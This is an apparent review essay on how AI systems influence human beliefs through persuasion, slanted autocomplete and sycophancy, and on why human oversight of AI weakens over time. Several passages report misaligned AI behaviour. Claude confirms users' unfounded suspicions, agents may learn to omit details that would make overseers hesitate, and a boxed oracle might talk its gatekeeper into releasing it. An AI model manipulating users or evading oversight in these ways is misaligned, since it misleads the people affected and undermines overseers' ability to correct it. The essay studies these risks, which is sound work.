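This makes it hard to say whether the AI persuaded people or manipulated them. It gave them reasons, which is what persuasion means, but if false claims work about as well as true ones, people can't be weighing them very carefully. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take the list's length as a sign of a strong case. A woman who changes her mind because of one fact about hospital waiting times has much more of a reason she can go back and check than one who gives in because she can't answer 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

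The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

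Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again asked people from the first three experiments for their opinions. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment got a new bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

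One conversation with a persuasive AI still has a small effect most of a year later. This is not very reassuring, because people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and no one yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. On the other hand, the experiments were unusually favourable to persuasion. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade and paid people to stay in a conversation that most people can normally leave. The human persuaders were also strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be much more persuasive than a debating champion.

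### Correcting false beliefs

AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which dialogues with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. But a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues found that AI can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

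A chatbot can talk someone out of a belief and still respect his autonomy. Suppose a man thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag appears to wave where there is no air. A chatbot explains that a rod held the flag out and that the flag kept swinging after the astronauts let go. He can watch the film again with this in mind. If he then drops the belief, he does so for a reason he understands, and his new opinion is probably more his own than the old one, especially if he had only ever heard one side. Withholding the explanation would not show much respect for his independence.

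But he might have been just as impressed by a well-presented falsehood. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. That a conversation changed his mind is therefore weak evidence that his new belief is true. He can judge the claims better if he can check them elsewhere, argue back and take his time. It also matters whether he asked for the conversation. A government that secretly sent chatbots to befriend conspiracy theorists might leave them with more accurate beliefs, but it would hide a fact most of them would want to know before deciding whom to trust.

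### Suggestions in a draft

Persuasion is less obvious when an AI finishes people's sentences than when someone argues with them in conversation. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an AI assistant that offered to continue the text whenever they paused, much as some email programs do. Hidden instructions from the researchers made the assistant argue that social media is either good or bad, even if the writer had just argued the opposite.

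*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant slanted towards one opinion were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that opinion as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held it. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", because the assistant can influence people just by making some opinions easier to express than others, without anyone writing a message or intending to persuade.

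*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people by some of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with an assistant that favoured testing ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

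About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. This is rather surprising, because people who disagreed with the suggestions would presumably be the most likely to refuse them. But they had to read a suggestion to refuse it, and reading it may have been enough to shift their opinions.

For the second experiment, the researchers asked people for their opinions weeks in advance so they could measure how far each person's views moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People with a slanted assistant again moved towards its position, and people without one did not move.

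The researchers also warned some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach made the shift smaller. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team, since similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Most people had not noticed a problem on their own. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

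The failed warning suggests that knowing about an influence doesn't protect a person's autonomy unless she can also do something about it. The researchers told people only that the assistant was biased. People could believe this and assume that they were correcting for it, without being able to see which of their thoughts had started with the assistant. Manipulation tends to fail once people see how it works, but the warning didn't explain how the assistant influenced them, so its failure doesn't show that the assistant was merely persuading them.

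In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write with an AI assistant. They had 19 people write with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them straight afterwards while playing back a screen recording of the text as it developed. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. When writers paused to think, a suggestion appeared, and they often began to judge it before they had finished working out their own idea. They then built on what it had brought up. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly.

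The writers still felt in full control because they could change any sentence. This control was less useful than it seemed, because removing a sentence they disagreed with would not supply an argument they had never thought of. Mor Naaman, who worked on all these studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI so that he knows the idea began with him. None of the experiments tested whether this works.

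Williams-Ceci's team did not try to establish why people's opinions follow what they write. People may adjust their opinions to fit their text because the mismatch is uncomfortable, or they may work out what they think partly from what they have written. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards.

AI may be able to change people's judgements even without giving arguments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI. The AI gave no reasons, but when it disagreed with people, they changed their answer about a third of the time. These were quick judgements about faces, so the result tells us little about how people form political views.

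Ordinary writing assistants may shift opinions less than the assistants in these experiments did. Jakesch and colleagues used a strong slant to see what was possible, and a commercial product probably has a weaker one that varies by topic. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions shortly after people finished writing, so the shift may fade, as it did after conversations with persuasive chatbots. Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania can be enough to decide an election, but these experiments did not measure votes, and a half-point shift on a question about fracking may not change anyone's vote. The more plausible worry is that a small slant could push many people in the same direction, because millions use the same few assistants.

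In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) propose the term "belief offloading" for the more lasting version of this influence, in which someone relies on an AI to form, keep or revise a belief. In their account, the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI wrote, then reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other situations. They stress that the person may feel entirely autonomous throughout, because the definition depends on what caused the belief. The experiments with writing assistants support the claim that AI text can cause people to adopt beliefs, but did not follow participants long enough to test the rest of the account.

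But the definition is very broad. A student who takes an idea from a lecture, uses it in an essay and still believes it ten years later seems to meet the same conditions. Guingrich and colleagues answer that a person who testifies to something passes on a belief, while an AI puts together a claim that the user would not have produced on her own. But good teachers also put together claims that their students would not have produced on their own. A belief that began with an AI can become someone's own if she later finds reasons for it that she can examine. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study would have found this difficult, because they didn't know which of their ideas to re-examine.

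### Agreement

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them, which may make them more certain of what they already believe and lead them to act on it. Sycophancy can have this effect when the belief is false or one-sided. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025) on real conflicts between people, which found that talking to a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair the relationship.

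Sharma and colleagues looked for such harm in ordinary use. Their 1.5 million conversations took place on Claude's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations themselves. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed obviously irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and wrote summaries that software sorted into groups of similar cases.

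The model rated three kinds of risk. In "reality distortion", the AI could lead users to believe something false, for instance by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. In "value judgement distortion", users let the AI make moral judgements for them, such as whether they are good people. In "action distortion", users let the AI make or carry out decisions that depend on their values, as when they send their partner a message it wrote.

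These ratings measure whether a conversation could have led to harm, not whether it did, because researchers usually can't tell from a single conversation what a user values or what he did next. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and much of what he understands about his illness. She could use that position to disempower him, but she does so only if she uses it against what he would consider his own interest.

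Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, appearing in 0.076 percent of Claude conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry this severe risk. But other chatbots have different users and behave differently, so Claude's rate may not apply to them.

The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5 percent for society and culture, and also for health and wellness. It was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly uses a chatbot to talk about her marriage.

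Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had really happened. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. One group of about 50 cases involved elaborate conspiracy theories and similar beliefs. Some of these people ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most kept their beliefs. In another group of about the same size, people sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted and then regretted it, with typical comments such as "It wasn't me."

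These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't go back to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also imprecise. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95 percent were within one level of each other, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" and a "severe" rating as agreement.

In the summaries, reality distortion usually began when a user voiced a suspicion. Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user came back with a larger one. Claude seldom invented the false belief. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. For example, a user might describe an ex-boyfriend's silence, ask what it meant, and get a confident answer that the evidence couldn't support. Users often built on these answers and rarely checked them against anything else.

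The evidence about values is much weaker. People asked Claude for moral verdicts, often about partners and family members. It sometimes called the other person "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom objected. But the researchers found no conversation in the December sample in which Claude had demonstrably distorted a user's value judgement. It may still have happened, because they could detect it only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may see nothing wrong. The experiments with writing assistants suggest that AI can influence how people apply their values, since opinions about the death penalty depend partly on values. Whether AI changes people's deeper values remains unknown.

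The findings also call for caution because the conversations, the chatbot and the models that rated it all came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked at the time. Outsiders can't read the transcripts to check whether Claude Opus 4.5 rated other Claude models fairly. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the study on their own data. The findings are not very flattering to Anthropic, so it is less likely that anyone shaped them to please the company, but an independent study would be far better evidence.

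Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 older conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. People talked more about risky subjects over time, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

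The rise came at about the same time as the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a change of model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have stopped using the thumbs down to complain about them, so emotional conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

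### Why approval can reward the wrong answers

In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of distortion. This doesn't prove that users liked the risky part, since a rating covers the whole conversation and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. But if people generally found such answers unpleasant, we would expect lower ratings.

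To train a chatbot, developers typically collect judgements about which of several answers people prefer and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. Suppose a man asks whether his sister was being selfish. If he prefers "yes, clearly" to "it might help to ask her", and enough people share his taste, training will make the first kind of answer more common. The scores reflect how he feels when he reads the answer, but not what happens later when he repeats it to his family.

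Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models has this effect. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit a disempowering answer from a chatbot, such as a direct moral verdict. They generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected those that the preference model scored highest. If the model gave disempowering answers higher scores, selecting more strictly by score should have made them more common, but their share barely changed.

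The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, made the chatbot neither more nor less likely to disempower people. This is only moderately good news, though better than the user ratings suggested. The result comes from artificial conversations and a single company's model. The method for spotting disempowering answers was also noisy, and sometimes labelled two answers with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

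The ratings suggest that asking people later, when they have seen the consequences, would help with some harms but not others. Conversations in which users had come to regret an action got far fewer thumbs up than average, so someone who came to regret sending her boyfriend a breakup message written by an AI might well rate the conversation badly a month later. But conversations in which users had adopted a false belief got more thumbs up than average. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him may be just as grateful to the chatbot a month later, because he still thinks it was right.

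## Can people oversee a system that shapes their own judgement?

People can catch an AI's mistakes fairly well when the mistakes are easy to see and they have the time, skill and power to act. They do much worse when the AI's work looks finished and plausible. It is even harder for them to notice a change in their own judgement, because they would have to use that same judgement to notice it. A man who wrongly believes his neighbours are spying on him, for example, can't do much to oversee a chatbot that agreed with him. A hospital or government office that relies on human oversight may face a milder form of this problem.

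### What an overseer needs

Suppose a radiologist checks software that looks for bleeding in head scans. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that she oversees it effectively if and only if she has four things. She needs causal power, meaning she can change the report or stop the software. She needs epistemic access, which includes knowing how the software tends to fail and what will happen if she overrules it. She needs enough self-control to direct her own attention. And she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to catch errors. A radiologist whose hospital pays her by the scan may know a great deal about the software and still sign whatever it produces. Sterz and colleagues admit that their account leaves a lot vague, since how much knowledge or power is enough depends on the job.

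Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the knowledge part into three conditions. The right information has to reach the overseer, she has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. If the software performs badly on children, for example, she may never be told, she may overlook a warning in the corner of the screen, or she may read the warning without realising that it applies to the patient in front of her. She also needs time, and Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

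An organisation can involve a person at different points. In the strictest arrangement, the AI proposes an action and nothing happens until a person approves it. Many AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, work this way when they pause for approval before deleting a file or running a command. Alternatively, the system can run by itself while someone watches and steps in if necessary, or someone can audit its decisions afterwards. An audit comes too late for anyone already harmed, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a hiring tool rejecting older applicants more often.

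Companies already depend heavily on human oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, suppliers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

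The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Neither article covers incentives or how much time an overseer should have, though "support" could include time.

None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. These dates reflect the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

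Knowing about automation bias seems to offer only weak protection against it. In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, telling people about the slant did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A benefits officer with eighty files to clear by five o'clock may know about automation bias but have no time to counter it. They also discuss the difficulty of enforcement. An inspector can check whether the officer attended a course, but not whether she was aware of her bias while working.

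Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for the police, border control and asylum authorities. Separate checks make sense, but Gaube and colleagues found a risk in adding a second overseer. In their example of a hiring system with two official overseers, it could become unclear which of them was responsible.

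### What overseers miss

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a silent defect. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. Many did check the code, but with generic tests that could not have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

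People can miss many errors even when they have a reason to look for them. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, participants who were paid for accuracy and given feedback on it still rejected only 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers. They had no official duty to oversee the chatbot, but it was wrong about half the time, which should have made it easier to distrust than a system that fails once a month.

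Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work more carefully when the stakes were high and less carefully after it had done well for a while. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Varying how closely they check is a fairly sensible use of limited attention, since checking everything would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. But it works poorly when failures are rare or hard to see, because nothing prompts people to start checking again.

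Overseers can also take on the errors they are supposed to correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. It had pulled their own estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring.

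A system's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much human checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an evaluation in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. Perhaps the system that needed less review gave better signs of when it was likely to be wrong.

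*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three expert reviewers judged the output of 280 research runs without knowing how the researchers had set up each one. If the supervising researcher noticed a design flaw and refused to approve publication, the run counted as a success for oversight. This measure is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad findings out of journals, but a supervisor who rejected too much would also score well. The setting also favours oversight, because an expert deciding on a whole study can give it far more attention than someone approving dozens of an agent's requests can give each one.

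### The circle

Oversight depends on people who can judge independently, and using the system may weaken that ability. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem long before chatbots, in chemical plants and similar industries where automatic controls had taken over the routine work. The remaining operators had to watch the controls and take over if something went wrong.

But skills fade when people don't use them. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one, and may make a fault worse when he takes over. He also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and he needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who must suddenly intervene can't prepare this way.

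Citing earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for an operator to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than he does. At best he can judge whether its decisions look acceptable, but his judgement was supposed to be inadequate. Of the difficulties she saw, this may be the most serious for AI. She worried, too, that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

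Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, the user stops paying close attention to what she approves. She also does less of the work herself, so she knows less about what a good plan looks like and reviews the next one less well.

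Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could then reinforce the problem through what they call a potential feedback loop. Suppose a tired user approves any plan with a confident summary, and the developer treats her approvals as evidence that the plans were good. The next version of the agent may write more confident summaries and leave out the details that would have made her hesitate, even if nobody intends this. User approval can reward sycophancy in a similar way, but here the agent also acts on what the user approves. Mitchell and colleagues do not show this loop occurring in a deployed product.

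Gaube and colleagues reach a similar point after setting out in detail how oversight should work. They acknowledge a "central dilemma" that using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it. Overseers get less practice and may not find out which of their judgements were wrong. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real ability to do so. When something goes wrong, the overseer becomes a scapegoat for the people who designed the system.

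A system that influences opinions can also weaken oversight by changing the standards its overseers use to judge it, a problem that Bainbridge's plants mostly lacked. Her operators could lose their skill, but a pressure gauge would still show a dangerous reading whatever they believed. A teacher who oversees an AI essay marker has no comparable instrument. After she has read its comments for two years, her idea of a good essay may have moved towards the AI's, so that she finds its marks reasonable even if she reads essays as skilfully as ever.

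Evidence supports the separate steps in this cycle better than the cycle as a whole. People miss plausible errors, and some perform worse without AI after using it, but studies of doctors have produced conflicting results, and no one has followed overseers for years to see whether their oversight gets steadily worse. An overseer also doesn't always have to be as capable as the system, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. For example, an engineer can test a bridge design by loading a model of it with weights, without knowing how the software arrived at the design.

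Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the plan unfolds. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. They also cite programmers who say their attention and skills are slipping, though these are only self-reports.

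Another objection is that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated such a system. They add that training AI on human preferences depends on people who can tell good output from output that merely pleases them.

### Overseeing decisions and overseeing effects on thinking

Most of this oversight concerns what an AI decides or does. A school might have a teacher read a sample of an AI tutor's answers every week, and she might correctly find them all accurate. She still wouldn't know whether her pupils could solve the problems without the tutor, because she would have to assess the pupils to find that out.

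The usual ways of allocating oversight can miss a system's influence on its users' judgement. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends matching human authority to risk. AI could do routine tasks such as data entry on its own, would need supervision for moderately risky tasks, and could only assist with dangerous ones such as surgery. This is a good way to divide attention among individual decisions, but it can miss harm that builds up across many users. A chatbot's answer to one person's question about fracking is almost harmless, but a slight slant in the same answer to ten million people may not be. The EU's rules require organisations to monitor the operation of a high-risk system and keep its logs for at least six months. Those logs may show what the system produced, but they don't show which tasks its users can still do without it.

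Overseeing AI's effects on thinking would require measuring whole populations. If one woman comes to favour the death penalty more after months of using an AI assistant, she may have found good reasons, and it would be wrong to treat her as damaged. But if the views of one assistant's users drift in one direction and the views of similar people who use another assistant do not, that calls for an explanation. Researchers could also measure how varied people's arguments are.

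It would also require unassisted baselines, measurements of what people can do or what they believe without the AI. The Polish colonoscopy researchers needed data from before the software arrived to test whether doctors had got worse. Once nearly all students have used AI since primary school, researchers will struggle to find a comparison group, and they can't go back and collect the missing data. Supervised exams help, but a fall in scores could have many causes.

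The assessors should not depend on the system they are assessing. If they use it to choose the questions, grade the answers and write up the findings, they may miss the same things it misses. This concern applies to the study by Sharma and colleagues, in which one Claude model rated conversations with other Claude models.

Several groups now do parts of this work. Anthropic has examined conversations with its own chatbot, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have measured how far chatbots move opinions, and university and hospital researchers have tested people after taking AI away. But these are separate studies, and no organisation seems to be responsible for repeating them regularly on the general population.

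A government that kept records of which citizens had changed their minds, and which chatbot they had used, would threaten independent thought. Anonymous samples and voluntary tests would reduce that danger. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern about monitoring overseers at work, since an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance. Overseers would then have a reason to improve their figures, perhaps by keeping a file open longer without reading it.

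### Keeping overseers able to judge

Employers can break the circle at several points. Rest breaks and rotation between tasks reduce fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This matters more for skill, because people practise doing the work themselves. Moving a tired reviewer from one approval queue to another may rest her, but it doesn't give her that practice.

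Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial gives some reason to hope that this would work, because doctors who stopped using AI found about as many polyps as they had before it. But if AI does help doctors find more polyps, a doctor who works without it to maintain her skills will tend to find fewer in the patients she examines that way. She could practise on recorded examinations instead, much as Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on control was impractical.

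Bainbridge also noticed that simulator training is limited because nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about. She therefore wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies instead of memorising responses. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

Training people to look for particular kinds of error in AI output seems more promising than reminding them to be careful. Many people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were careful enough to run tests but chose the wrong ones. A useful course might give people flawed code and have them design a test that exposes the flaw.

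Organisations can test whether oversight works by planting known errors in an AI's output and counting how many the overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest giving an overseer who misses planted errors a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling overseers afterwards which errors were planted would largely avoid this problem, since they could then judge the system on its real record. Someone must also remove the planted errors before they do harm.

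Having overseers write down their own judgement before they see the AI's also helps to prevent anchoring, and it leaves a record for later audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overseers should give reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements. This is a good idea because, if only disagreements required reasons, an overseer who approved everything would never have to explain a decision.

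The drawback is that people do much of the work twice. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. It would probably be better to duplicate the work only for a random sample of cases and for the most serious ones. A second opinion from a colleague is also less useful if she uses the same software, since both people may have picked up the same mistake from it.

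None of this helps if the overseer doesn't want to find errors. Mitchell and colleagues would not give the job to anyone who benefits when the AI's work is approved. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the work stimulating and giving overseers autonomy. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch it to manual. Those operators evidently still wanted to use their skills, and their employer could have arranged for them to do so.

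A different AI could also check the first one without getting tired. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93 because their findings only partly overlapped. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, and checking these could take up much of the time that the extra systems save.

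All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small number, but omissions are especially important for independent thinking because an assistant can narrow someone's view of a question by never mentioning an argument. A second AI may not notice its absence. Systems from different companies may also share gaps if their developers trained them on similar text.

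In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 percent. But when they planted 90 mistakes themselves, the checker found only 60 percent. An overseer who looks only where the checker points will miss the rest, and over time she may lose the habit of looking anywhere else. She should sometimes search material that it has not flagged, both to find errors and to learn how far she can trust it. The broken alarm in Bainbridge's control room poses the same problem, and adding a third AI to check the checker would not solve it, because someone would still have to check that AI.

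Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits do not depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of decision, so they can still work after it has weakened. A hospital or bank that is willing to pay for them can probably keep its oversight of an AI's decisions reasonably effective. But someone who uses a chatbot at home has no rota and no auditor planting errors in her conversations. The company tells her that the chatbot can make mistakes and that she should check important information, which makes her the overseer of a system that may also be influencing what she considers important.

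## Does restricting what an AI may do also restrict its influence?

Limiting an AI to answering questions is a real protection, because the AI can't delete a file or move money by itself. But it can still affect the world through people who act on its answers, and limiting its actions doesn't limit how much those people rely on it. In a mathematical model from 2026, reliance can keep growing even when every answer passes a safety check. Nobody has tested the model's assumptions on people, and the model leaves out any change in what people want.

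### An AI that only answers questions

Researchers worried about very capable AI have long considered building it as an "oracle", a system that answers questions and does nothing else. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways of controlling such a system. Engineers would isolate the computer, give it no machinery to operate, and exchange only text with it. This limit on action is appealing because people can ignore an answer they don't like.

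*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper, adds the political argument that libertarians, communists and religious groups would never agree on the values of an AI that acts on its own, but could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper concludes that oracles are strictly safer than AIs that can act, though still not very safe. People could fall for a trap, let the oracle talk them into releasing it, or end up "simply becoming dependent" on it. An economy might come to need the oracle so much that nobody would dare switch it off.

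The paper's evidence that a confined AI could get out just by talking to people comes from a role-playing game. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to persuade other people to let him out, even though they would get $10 for refusing. He succeeded in three of five attempts. Five games with one persuader don't prove much, but they make it harder to assume that a human gatekeeper will refuse.

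Even an honest answer can change what it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated an oracle that forecasts company profits for investors and customers who react to the forecasts. If the oracle publishes a forecast, a company's profit becomes 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 10.5 would come true, but only because the oracle published it.

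Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed an oracle that earns a reward only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden from everyone. An automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. Because the oracle earns no reward when anyone reads its answer, it has no incentive to manipulate readers, at least on questions whose answers a machine can check. People could still come to rely on the forecasts more and more because they are good.

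Their other proposal was to let the oracle choose only from a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no. They warned that its reward must then depend on one answer at a time. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

### How advice can build reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, applies a similar worry to the person who reads the answers. His paper is a theoretical preprint, with proofs and computed examples but no experiments on people. He gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, and no single direction harmed her.

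The model divides time into rounds. In each round the adviser sends a message and the person acts. With probability ε (epsilon) she does what the message recommends, and with probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway. So ε is her reliance, measured as the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. At 0 she ignores the adviser completely, and at 1 it might as well be acting directly. Reliance changes from one round to the next by this rule:

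ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here t is the round number, ε(t) is reliance in that round, and δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades each round. The symbol η (eta) stands for how strongly a message builds reliance. It is zero for a plain, helpful answer and higher for a message that flatters the user or encourages her to depend on the adviser. The factor 1 − ε(t) is the share of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so reliance grows more slowly as this share shrinks.

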